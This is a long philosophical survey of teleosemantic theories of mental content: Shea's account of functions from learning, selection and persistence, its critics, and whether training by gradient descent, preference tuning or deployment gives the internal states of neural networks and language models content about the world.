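The participant's points have no evolutionary value, and we can explain how they shaped her responses without knowing why people like money. In another of Shea's examples, a child learns to clap at the right moments because it makes a parent smile. Making the parent smile is then a function of the clapping, whatever natural selection favoured.

If an animal instead inherited a similar arrangement from ancestors that had benefited from it, its inner states would have content for the same sort of reason. Their correlations with the world would explain how the animal performs its task, and a state that misrepresented the world would explain a failure. Dretske held that only learned content can explain what an animal does. Shea thinks this is a mistake. On his account, learned and evolved contents have different histories but explain behaviour in the same way.

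Not all learning gives a state a function of its own. Babies prefer to look at faces, which helps them learn to recognise individual people. Shea agrees with Millikan that a baby's new state can derive the function of tracking a particular person from the mechanism that produced it, even if nobody rewards this recognition. Classical conditioning is a much more general mechanism, whose evolved function is only to pick up useful patterns. A new association therefore has a very indeterminate function until it guides behaviour and feedback stabilizes the results. Garson and Papineau, by contrast, hold that a dog's new connection already represents that food will follow the bell.

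### Duplicates that start to learn

Shea accepts that a newly formed duplicate like Swampman has no content at first, but thinks that this soon changes. Suppose lightning creates two macaques. One reaches for any grape it sees, while the other reaches 15 degrees to the right. Shea sees no substantial sense in which one succeeds and the other fails when they first appear, since nothing has yet made getting grapes their task. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey and strengthened its tendency to reach for them. The second monkey's way of reaching has not been reinforced like this. If the first monkey later misses a grape because of an error in its visual system, one of its states has misrepresented where the grape is.

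This makes the delay much shorter than on theories that require generations of selection, but doesn't remove it. The first monkey's first reach for a grape looks just as successful as its tenth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) suggests that trained neural networks could acquire content in the same way, despite having no evolutionary past.

### Does content depend on our interests?

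In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) accepts that the correlations Shea cites are objective, but argues that his way of choosing among them is not objective. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make the frog's fibres fire, and Egan thinks none of these relations is more direct than the others. The explanation that mentions nutrition seems simpler only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. If content depends on which explanations people find simple, it depends partly on people and not only on the frog.

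Shea, in a reply also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers that content depends on what stabilized the behaviour. Suppose a rat finds food by setting off from a place in a maze where the floor has a black dot. The rat's inner state correlates with both the place and the dot, but its route led to food because of where it started, not because of the dot. Similarly, the frog survived because it ate a fly, not because the fly was black.

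One could object that the colour did help, because the frog wouldn't have snapped at something it couldn't see. Shea can reply that once the frog has snapped, the object's colour doesn't affect whether the snap benefits the frog. This seems enough to exclude *small dark thing* without relying on anyone's preferences. But Shea grants that it may be unclear whether the cause of the benefit is the object's being a fly or its being nutritious and in flight.

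The intermediate states in the picture experiment need a different answer, because the points depended on whether a picture was an A, not on which A it was. In the book, Shea settled this by asking which set of contents gives the better explanation, which invites Egan's objection. His reply to her suggests a better answer, that an earlier state gets its content from its part in causing a later state to correlate with the condition that matters. If the output state tracks A pictures because each intermediate state tracks one picture, that is a fact about how the participant's brain does the task.

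Egan also argues that content is unnecessary. A scientist can describe the inner states, what they correlate with and how they lead to success, without adding that they represent anything. Egan accepts that the states exist, and Mace and Roskies's *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* describes her later book as realist about vehicles (the states themselves) and pragmatist about content. Shea replies that correlations alone don't explain why some outcomes count as successes, so the scientist must also mention how those outcomes became stabilized. Egan could include this history and still avoid the word "represents", but her description would then mention everything that Shea thinks content consists in, so it is hard to see what she would be denying.

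### Does cognitive science explain success?

In a commentary on Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Rupert (2021) objects to Shea's reliance on success and failure. Rupert thinks that cognitive scientists want to know why behaviour differs from what chance would predict. When people answer questions about a page they have read, for example, their answers correlate with the text. On his view, psychologists can explain this correlation without explaining what makes the answers successes, just as meteorologists explain hurricanes without explaining what makes them bad. Psychologists also study behaviour that is hard to call either a success or a failure, such as throwing a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, or being more likely to think of the word "lamp" after a subliminal glimpse of "stamp".

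In another reply under the same title, Shea points out that success in his sense can be good or bad. Catching a child who falls off a climbing frame can be a success, and so can stabbing someone in the heart. He also separates the question of which behaviours count as successes from that of which behaviours cognitive scientists explain. States that get their content from successful behaviour could then help explain many other things people do.

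Rupert had anticipated this kind of reply. In Shea's theory, two inner states are of the same type only if the brain processes them in the same way. If the brain processes a state differently when someone throws a can-opener than it did when the state acquired its content, the state may not be of the same type, and the content may not carry over. Shea's reply leaves this problem open. The problem limits how much behaviour the theory can explain, but it doesn't affect cases like the picture experiment, where feedback clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

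### Does persistence set a standard?

Feedback makes the participant more likely to press F for an A picture and less likely to press J. Persistence doesn't favour one response over another in this way, as a little arithmetic shows. The chance that an organism will produce an outcome F in the next hour is

P(F) = P(alive) · P(F | alive)

Suppose a bacterium changes direction when it meets more of a harmful chemical, and also twitches now and then to no effect. If it is alive, it has a 20 per cent chance of changing direction in the next hour and a 10 per cent chance of twitching. Escaping the chemical has just raised its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. The overall chance that it will change direction therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.18, and the chance that it will twitch rises from 0.05 to 0.09, an increase of 80 per cent in both cases. Learning, by contrast, changes P(F | alive), the chance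 of a response F given that the organism is alive, and does so for some responses and not others.

Shea himself notes that the effect of persistence "is not specific to F". Hartog (2026) turns this into an objection in *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*. If correct representation is to explain success, something has to set a standard of success. Hartog argues that a process sets such a standard only if it favours some outcomes over alternatives because of their consequences. Natural selection and learning do this, but an organism's survival alone doesn't seem to.

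Hartog's text is the abstract of a student thesis, presented at a research symposium at Oberlin College, so it states the argument only briefly. The closest published view seems to be Garson's requirement that things compete to be retained, which he introduced to deal with rocks, not to criticise Shea. Reviewers of Shea's book have said little about persistence. Rupert says in a footnote that it raises unaddressed questions, without pursuing them, and Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, also mentions it only in a footnote. Paul Griffiths made a different objection to persistence theories in 2009, based on the males of some small Australian marsupials, which put so much into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. Shea replies that natural selection gives this behaviour its function, which is a good answer to Griffiths but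 not to Hartog.

Shea could say that only what helped the bacterium survive has a function, which would include changing direction but not twitching. This separates functions from side effects, but Shea also wants an outcome's history to explain why the system produces it. The bacterium's escape explains why it is still there to change direction, but not why it changes direction instead of swimming on. Hartog's objection therefore seems to show that persistence provides a weaker standard than the other two processes, if it provides one at all.

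### Are the three sources one kind of thing?

The difference becomes clearer when we set the three processes side by side.

| | Natural selection | Learning with feedback | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What past success preserves or spreads | A tendency in a population | A tendency in one individual | One individual, with all its tendencies |
| Time needed | Generations | One trial or more | Part of a lifetime |
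| Favours an outcome over its alternatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can make the outcome more robust | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

The last row matters because Shea groups the processes together on the grounds that they help explain why organisms produce outcomes robustly. He grants that persistence doesn't explain this alone, but points out that an animal has to stay alive to learn. However, being a condition for learning doesn't make persistence a process of the same kind.

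The processes can also conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a task function from learning, though pressing doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Shea accepts such cases and says content explains less in them than when all three processes agree, as they do for Jayla. But he gives no rule for deciding between the functions, so he has the same problem with conflicting contents as Garson.

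Sánchez argues more broadly, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, that it is hard to see how the historical and non-historical parts of Shea's theory complement each other. In the picture experiment, they seem to explain different things. The history of points explains why pressing F for an A is a success, and the correlations explain how the participant manages it. But robustness connects the two, because a correlation can help to fix content by explaining how she gets the answers right in varied conditions, as well as how the points stabilized her responses.

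Natural selection and learning with feedback have more in common with each other than either has with persistence. Shea never claimed that the three sources share an essence, and a list can be useful without one, but his theory would lose little by dropping persistence. In most animals, the behaviour that keeps them alive is also behaviour that selection or learning has favoured. The theory would mainly lose cases where an organism has a useful new trait and can't learn, such as a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new sugar. Without persistence, the new trait couldn't give the bacterium's states any content until there had been selection among its descendants.

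## Does training give a neural network's states content? (2021–2026)

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights step by step to reduce error. This is learning from feedback, so on Shea's account it can give the network's states functions. Someone who thinks only selection creates functions will be less sure, because nothing seems to compete in such a network. There is just one set of weights, and each step replaces the old weights with new ones.

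### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks only some machine learning resembles natural selection. In *supervised learning*, a network receives examples with the correct answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the animals they show. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "instructional", because the answers specify what the network should have produced. He calls reinforcement learning "selectional", because the program has to try different actions and evaluate the results. Whoever supplies the reward need not know which action was right.

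A network with one weight, *w*, illustrates the contrast. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the input and the correct output are both 1. If the error is ½(*w* − 1)², its slope is *w* − 1. Starting from 0.5 with a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight to 0.6 and then to 0.68. It never tries a smaller weight and rejects it. But the weight eventually settles very close to 1, where the slope is almost zero, and stays there because it produces the right output. Gradient descent is therefore a stabilizing process, since it keeps a feature because of the feature's effects, even if it doesn't choose among rivals.

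Gradient descent may also differ less from selection than it seems to. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and keeps or rejects them depending on the error. They proved that when the changes are very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with some random noise, and that averaging over many separate runs removes the noise. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent involves competing variants, any more than the replicator equation showed that Joan's hypotheses reproduce. But if two networks reached the same weights, one by keeping useful mutations and the other by gradient descent, it would be strange for only the first to have states with functions, just as it would have been strange to distinguish between the two pigeons whose connections changed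 in different ways.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further and counts gradient descent as selection. It considers the objection that the weight changes are not random, because the slope biases them towards improvement, and replies that allowing biased search does little harm. The changes are not blind by Campbell's definition, since a change is more likely to occur if it would reduce the error. But Campbell wanted to explain how something could come to fit its surroundings without anyone foreseeing the fit. Calculating a slope doesn't require foresight, so the bias doesn't make the explanation circular.

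Representations may also compete inside a single network. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) suggests that a network's random starting weights provide a pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns. Because nothing renews the pool, this would be only one round of selection. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, observed something similar in networks that learned *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks represented numbers as points on circles. At first they had traces of many circles, on which the numbers went round at different rates, but the circles competed for limited resources and only a few survived. The survivors tended to have strong initial signals and steep gradients. A steep gradient means that strengthening a circle would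 reduce the error a lot, so survival depended partly on a circle's usefulness and partly on how strong it was at the start.

These circles come close to meeting Garson's requirement that some things last at the expense of others. It is less clear that every state of a large network has competed with others in this way. A theory that requires competition may therefore give functions to only some of a network's states, while Shea's theory can give them to any state that training kept because of its effects.

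### Functions without goals

Butlin argues that training can give a network functions without giving it goals. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It assigns a probability to each category, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the correct category more probable. After some training, one pattern of activity occurs mainly with pictures of pandas and makes the network answer "panda". It has this effect partly because it correlated with panda pictures during training. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency, as the bird with the red pellets does. Yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, so Butlin concludes that the conditions are too weak.

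What AlexNet lacks, in his view, is *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning can teach this. One common method estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

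*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and *a*′ is the best action available there. The formula subtracts the old estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), from a new one based on the reward and the new situation.

Suppose that a simulated bird can either eat a crumb worth 3, which ends the run, or push a leaf aside. Pushing the leaf earns nothing but uncovers a pellet worth 10, and eating the pellet ends the run. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. If the bird happens to push the leaf and eat the pellet three times in a row, this is the result:

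| Run | Error for pushing the leaf | New estimate for pushing | Error for eating the pellet | New estimate for eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first run, the program doesn't raise its estimate for pushing the leaf, because it hasn't yet learned that pellets have any value. In the second, the higher estimate for eating a pellet raises the estimate for pushing. After the third, the estimate for pushing the leaf is higher than the estimate for eating the crumb, although pushing has never earned a reward by itself.

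AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. According to Butlin, the same is true of a language model that learns only to predict the next word in existing text. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but such effects didn't influence its training. Butlin would also say that a network trained by supervised learning to copy the simulated bird's choices has no goal. That network would push the leaf too, but its training would have depended only on which choices were correct, not on what they led to.

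Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that reinforcement learning in modern AI contains supervised learning, because the program learns to predict future reward and corrects its predictions against its own later estimates. Every row of the table is a correction of this sort. Barto's distinction between instruction and selection therefore doesn't neatly separate the two methods. Butlin's distinction still holds, because the program corrects its estimate for pushing based on what pushing led to, and AlexNet's training never makes this kind of correction.

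Even if Butlin is right about goals, a system without goals can have states with content. If a picture of a badger produces AlexNet's "panda" pattern, the network has made a mistake by the standard its training established. But the pattern could be about pandas, pictures of pandas, or pictures that people label "panda", and training rewarded responses to all three equally. The same uncertainty is central to the debate about language models.

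### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, since each definition would lead only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask a similar question about language models, which turn words into *vectors*, or lists of numbers. If a model has learned only from text, how could one of its vectors be about uranium, and not just about how the word "uranium" relates to other words?

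Their answer combines two familiar conditions. The model's state must carry information about uranium, and it must have the function of carrying that information. They think models easily meet the first condition. A model is connected to enriched uranium through the people who have written about it, but most people are connected to it just as indirectly and can still think about it.

The second condition is harder to meet. In *pre-training*, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The error for each prediction is

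*L* = −log P(the token that comes next in the text)

Suppose a text says, wrongly, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model's error is about 1.39 if it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gives it 0.5. Predicting "Canberra" does not reduce the error. So the standard of success seems to be what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

Grindrod concludes that pre-training does not provide functions that involve the world. He argues that a model could predict text just as well in an invented language whose words stood for nothing. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't always require states that track the world, but such states could still develop when the text is about the world, because what a network learns depends on what produced the patterns in its data.

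Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's *proximate* function is to predict tokens, but they think a model can also have *ultimate* functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, just as a heart pumps blood by contracting. They offer two arguments that these ultimate functions can involve the world.

### The argument from preference tuning

After pre-training, developers usually give a model further training, or *fine-tuning*. One kind, *preference tuning*, uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The developers may train a separate program to predict these judgments and use its scores as rewards, or they may adjust the model directly to make the preferred answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simplified case in which the judges care only about accuracy:

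1. A model that has finished pre-training answers the same question in two ways, and judges choose the more accurate answer.
2. The training changes the model's weights to make answers like the chosen one more probable.
3. Some of the model's internal states carry information about the facts in question. Training favours these states because they help the model to give accurate answers.
4. The states thereby acquire the function of carrying this information.
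5. If the model later gives a false answer because one of these states is wrong about the facts, the state has misrepresented them.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a language model's states have content. He thinks pre-training makes these models so impressive, and that fine-tuning was a fairly marginal addition. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated machine might not.

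Their reply seems right, and Dretske's theory suggests why a small amount of training could matter so much. Reward gave the bird's existing indicator of red pellets control over pecking. Fine-tuning might similarly recruit states that pre-training had produced. It would then give content only to states that helped produce the accurate answers, so it might do little for topics the judges never considered. The premise that fine-tuning is marginal has also become less plausible. In a 2026 post about their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do.

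### The argument from pre-training, and Othello

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pre-training may be enough to give a model's states content in some domains. People can describe the same situation in many ways. If each of a hundred facts could appear in a thousand different sentences, a model could either memorise 100,000 sentences or learn the hundred facts and how people express them. Learning the facts uses the network's limited resources more efficiently, so training pushes the model to develop states that track the situations the text describes.

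The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then become the player's own. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from written lists of moves. They gave it no information about the board or the rules. They used *probes*, small programs for reading a particular property from a network's activity, and found that the activity encoded the current board position.

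A successful probe shows only that the network carries the information, and the network might not use it. Neel Nanda and colleagues tested whether it does in the same year by changing the network's activity. They found directions in that activity that corresponded to a square being "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquired the function of tracking the board position because tracking it helped the network predict legal moves.

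The experiments are good evidence that predicting text can produce states that track something other than the text's surface patterns. But the list of moves completely determines the position, so whenever a disc is "mine", the list also belongs to a certain large class of lists. A state could in principle be about the disc or about the class of lists. The position explains the network's successful predictions much more simply, but as Egan argued about the frog, simplicity for us may not determine what a state is about. If a program generated the games, there may never have been a physical board. The state would then be about a position in an abstract game, which would make it less like a belief about uranium than it first appears.

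Later work fits the idea that training can favour states that match the structure of a task. For example, the circles that Ding and colleagues found in 2024 match the structure of modular addition, in which numbers go round in a circle. But this doesn't always happen. Rothschild points out that deep networks have not recovered Newton's laws from observations of physical systems that obey them, even with a great deal of data. So a network's success at prediction doesn't by itself show that it tracks whatever produced the data. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière still consider the argument from pre-training most plausible for domains with strict formal rules, such as board games.

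Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a function while someone is using it, with no change to its weights. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave a model several colour names with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of another colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that such examples set a standard of success that depends on colours and not just on words. Cojocariu replies in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) that this case is even more obviously confined to language than the others. The case fits Millikan's account better than one based on retention. Like the chameleon's skin colour, the model's state is new, but it may derive a function from a mechanism that training favoured because it adapts to whatever examples the model receives.

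### The same weights with different histories

Both arguments make content depend on how a model got its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an accidental duplicate would therefore have no content. Suppose developers train one model in the usual way, and a second, untrained model happens to start with exactly the same weights. The two would produce the same text, but the second model's states would be about nothing, because no history would make some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little further training could begin to change this, as learning does for Shea's accidental macaques. An ordinary copy of the first model is different because its weights come from the original's training.

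In another case, which they call *Lucky Pre-Training*, the second model goes through pre-training but not fine-tuning, and by an extraordinary coincidence ends up with the same weights as a model that has had both. If pre-training can give states content, some of the lucky model's states have content. But states that get their content from preference tuning in the ordinary model would have none in the lucky one.

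This is harder to accept than the verdict on the untrained model, because the lucky model has learned a great deal. A similar case could arise on a smaller scale without extraordinary luck. One model might develop a state that distinguishes true statements about chemistry from false ones because judges rewarded accuracy, and another might develop the same state because it was trained on careful textbooks. If only the judges' rewards provided the right function, the first state would be about chemistry and the second would not, even though both played the same role. Coelho Mollo and Millière can avoid this result if pre-training on textbooks also provides the function, which requires their more tentative argument to hold outside board games.

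### Is the content about text, beliefs or the world?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that neither pre-training nor fine-tuning selects states for tracking the world. On this view, a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of the model's answers.

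The argument about beliefs has some force because judges make mistakes. Suppose that they assess a hundred statements and are wrong about four. A model that tracks what the judges believe can satisfy them every time, while one that tracks the truth will satisfy them only 96 times. The judges' beliefs therefore explain the rewards better than the facts do. The general problem is like the one with red and round pellets:

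| Kind of training | What it favours | When this differs from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people wrote | When people wrote something false |
| Preference tuning for accuracy | What the judges think is accurate | When the judges are mistaken |
| An automatic check, such as running the model's code | Whatever passes the check | When the check misses a fault |

But this reasoning may lead to implausible conclusions in other cases. When the father taught his daughter to recognise robins, his approval also depended on what he believed. If he had mistaken a few finches for robins, she would have learned to call those finches "robins" too. It would be odd to conclude that her state was about her father's beliefs, even though they fully explain his approval. Perhaps beliefs are only a step in the causal chain between the facts and the reward, as light is a step between a pellet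 and a bird's eye.

The comparison is imperfect because the girl's state responds to birds, whereas a language model's state responds to sentences. On theories that base content on the information a system uses, such as Neander's, there is therefore more reason to think the model's state is about text. On theories that base content on what explains success, the state can be about the world, but only if accuracy, and not just approval, explains why training kept it. Appealing to what the developers wanted would bring in intentions that already have content. An automatic check at least removes the judge's beliefs from each decision. For example, if a model is rewarded when the program it writes correctly sorts a list, the reward depends on what the program does.

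Cojocariu grants that gradient descent is selection, but argues that it selects for the wrong thing. A frog's detector evolved because catching flies kept frogs alive, so the frog's own dealings with the world set the standard. A language model's states persist because they help produce adequate language. Even when judges reward accuracy, it is their experience that connects the standard with the world, and the model merely borrows that connection. He concludes that teleosemantics has always assumed a creature already in contact with its surroundings, and that nobody noticed this assumption until language models appeared.

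Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars with a language model trained on Earth. As they get used to weak gravity and deadly air, their use of "heavy" and "outside" changes. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until it receives new text. Cojocariu concludes that its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. But a frog would also keep snapping if someone replaced all its flies with pellets, and teleosemanticists treat this as a standard case of misrepresentation. A map of Earth is still about Earth when someone takes it to Mars. So the example shows that the model can't keep up with changes by itself, but not that its states lack content.

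Being trained to meet someone else's standard doesn't seem to rule out content either. The participant who learned to sort pictures by pressing F or J was also meeting an experimenter's standard, and her survival didn't depend on it. Cojocariu could answer that she was already in contact with the world in other ways. He holds that an organism needs this contact, which comes from its own experience, before its words can refer to anything. But his view is a substantial alternative to teleosemantics, and someone who accepts Shea's or Papineau's account has no obvious reason to add this requirement.

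*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also stresses that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who provide its text and feedback. It draws on *inferentialism*, the view that a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning, and takes the fact that models invent things as further evidence that they do not represent the world. But an invented claim could equally be a misrepresentation, and a state can misrepresent only if it already has content. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats a whole language model as a scientific model and argues that it represents a class of appropriate writing. Some of the model's internal states could still be about something else.

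### Content without a history of selection

Other arguments that language models represent the world do not rely mainly on the models' training history. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) test models against several leading theories of representation. They cite experiments with probes to argue that patterns of activity inside the models carry information about the world, and they argue that these patterns also mirror the structure of what they represent. They think this is strong evidence that the patterns refer to things and can be true or false.

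This makes the case for content easier, and if carrying information or sharing a structure were enough for content, the case would also apply to a model whose weights were identical by accident. But carrying information doesn't explain how a state can be wrong, for the same reason that Colleen's spots can't falsely mean measles. Shared structure alone doesn't explain it either, because a network's states resemble many things in many ways. For example, if a probe shows that a model's states for two neighbouring cities are close together, those states correspond to a map of the region, but also to how often people mention the two cities together.

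Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees that a correspondence isn't enough and must also play the right role in explaining how the model performs a task. Suppose a model uses distances between its internal states to answer questions about which of two cities is nearer to Paris. If the correspondence between those distances and the real ones explains why the model's answers are right, it might give the states content about places. Williams thinks it is hard to see how a model's tasks could involve real places when it deals only with text, but he still considers content about the world a live empirical possibility.

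This proposal relies on a different relation between a state and the world, but it still needs a standard of success. The model's task could be to give the true distance or to continue the text as a person would. If a widely copied atlas contains an error, these tasks require different answers, and the correspondence alone doesn't determine which is correct. Training history is one way to decide. A structural account may therefore supplement a training-based account more easily than replace it. In Shea's theory, for example, correspondence and correlation are two ways of performing a function that something else determines.

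### Cameras, robots and unfamiliar concepts

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that giving a model a camera or a body would settle whether its states have content. CLIP, for example, receives images as well as words, but the only standard of success in its training was whether it matched photographs with their captions. Attaching a trained language model to a robot doesn't give the model's states new functions if the training that shaped them had nothing to do with the robot's movements.

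Many of the doubts about training on text don't apply when training depends on what a robot does. In 2026 Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, information about the robot's body and records of its movements. They argue that training keeps some of these systems' states because those states help to choose actions with the right results. This still doesn't settle whether a state represents, say, *cup* or *graspable thing of this shape*.

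Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the content of a trained system's states might not match human concepts. A network keeps whatever distinctions help it predict text or earn rewards, which may not be the ones people make. For instance, AlexNet's "panda" pattern might group some pandas with pictures of bamboo, because pandas and bamboo often occurred together and the difference rarely affected its score. If so, "panda" would be only a rough translation of the pattern's content, and a researcher who took it literally could count a response as a mistake when the network had represented the picture correctly.

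## Designers' intentions or training history? (1987–2026)

People usually train a neural network for a purpose. Philosophers have traditionally thought that most artifacts get their functions only from such purposes. A pen is for writing because people make and use pens to write. If trained networks are like pens, their training history may matter much less to their content than the theories based on selection or feedback imply.

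Dretske held the traditional view that simple devices get their content from their designers. In his account of the thermostat, which Stich summarises, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, so its shape indicates the temperature. The strip represents the temperature because the designer gave it the job of indicating it. If someone holds a match under the strip, it bends as it would in a hot room. It then misrepresents the room's temperature, but only because the designer wanted it to track that temperature rather than its own.

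The strip's content, like the fuel gauge's, depends on somebody's thoughts. Dretske illustrated the drawback in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. A recipe that lists candy among its ingredients doesn't teach anyone what candy is, even if the candy comes from somebody else. An account of thought that relies on other people's attitudes has the same fault. But the fault doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a thermostat represents, as long as something else explains what designers think.

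### Dretske on artificial intelligence

Dretske drew a much stronger conclusion in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). According to Butlin, he thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. This fits his view that only learned representations can act as reasons. The thermostat's strip turns on the furnace because an engineer wired it that way, so what the strip represents doesn't explain what the thermostat does.

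But in a machine that learns, engineers don't make all the connections. Butlin finds Dretske's conclusion surprising because Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in *Explaining Behavior*. Dretske could reply that a machine stops being artificial, in the relevant sense, once it has learned. But then his claim would be mainly about the word "artificial", and it would leave open whether trained machines can think.

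Paul McNamara questioned the argument on different grounds in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). A system can acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has can begin to represent something. Engineers could therefore build in a state that has no content yet but is bound to acquire it. Suppose a robot leaves the factory with a detector already connected to its brakes, and feedback preserves the connection because braking prevents collisions. The detector's state might then acquire exactly the content the engineers predicted. Dretske could still object that this content explains only why the connection lasts, not why it exists, since the engineers made it.

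### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett's vending machine example comes from *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. The machine, which he calls a "two-bitser", accepts American quarters. A quarter puts it into a physical state, Q. A worthless slug of the right size and weight does too, but then the machine has made an error. Then someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, also produces Q. Lecture notes from Rutgers University quote Dennett's conclusion that accepting a different set of coins now counts as a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it hasn't learned anything, but an American quarter is now a kind of slug, as a quarter-balboa was in the United States.

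On Dennett's view, there may be no exact moment when Q changed its meaning, because Q has no meaning apart from the job that people have chosen the machine to do. Most philosophers would accept this about vending machines, but would add that Q has only *derived* content, which depends on somebody else's thoughts, while human thoughts have *original* content, which does not. Dennett rejected this distinction. He held that people are in effect artifacts too, designed by natural selection, and that their states have content only because of the jobs they do.

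The comparison seems right in one respect, since both kinds of content depend on something beyond the system's present structure. But the vending machine's content depends on what its owners think, while natural selection involves no thought. So Dretske can agree that human content comes from a history of selection or learning and still deny that this explains content by appeal to something that already has it.

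Millikan's theory covers both sources of function. Screwdrivers exist today partly because people copied earlier ones that turned screws well, so they have a direct proper function, as hearts and words do. A completely new gadget is not a copy of anything, but it derives a function from its maker's intention, which itself has the function of bringing about what the maker intends. One object can have both kinds of function. If someone makes an ordinary screwdriver to open paint tins, copying gives it the function of turning screws and the maker's intention gives it the function of opening tins. The two can conflict, as they did when a speaker said "Open the door" to set off a booby trap.

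### Why trained networks are a hard case

The designer of a thermostat knows what its strip is for, but engineers who train a network don't have this kind of knowledge about its parts. In supervised learning, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it, researchers first choose an architecture, meaning an arrangement of units and connections. This defines a large set of possible networks that differ only in their weights and biases. The researchers then supply examples, and an algorithm, usually based on gradient descent, selects one network from the set. Finally, they test it on examples kept out of training. Nobody decides at any stage that a certain unit will respond to fur. The final values of the weights aren't chosen by anyone either, and there are a million weights between two fully connected layers of 1,000 units each.

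In 2024 Clint Hurshman concluded that the components of such opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions. Williams, in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), reports the argument briefly, and it seems to go like this:

1. A component gets a function from people's intentions only if they have beliefs about how it helps the whole to work.
2. The engineers of an opaque network have no such beliefs about its components.
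3. So those components have no functions that come from intentions.

The network as a whole can still have a purpose, and its components may get functions from another source. Training is the obvious candidate because it shapes the components regardless of what the engineers believe. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, for example, Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error during training.

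### Deployment functions

Williams, who had earlier written about whether structural correspondences can give language models content, rejects Hurshman's first step. He presented an alternative in July 2026 at the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP 2026. It has two definitions:

A system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.

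A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to a deployment function of the system by doing F.

A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, although much of its training consisted of predicting the next word. If one of its internal states helps it answer by carrying information about uranium, that state has the function of carrying that information, even if nobody knows the state exists.

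Williams supports this with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Researchers found in 2017 that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function.

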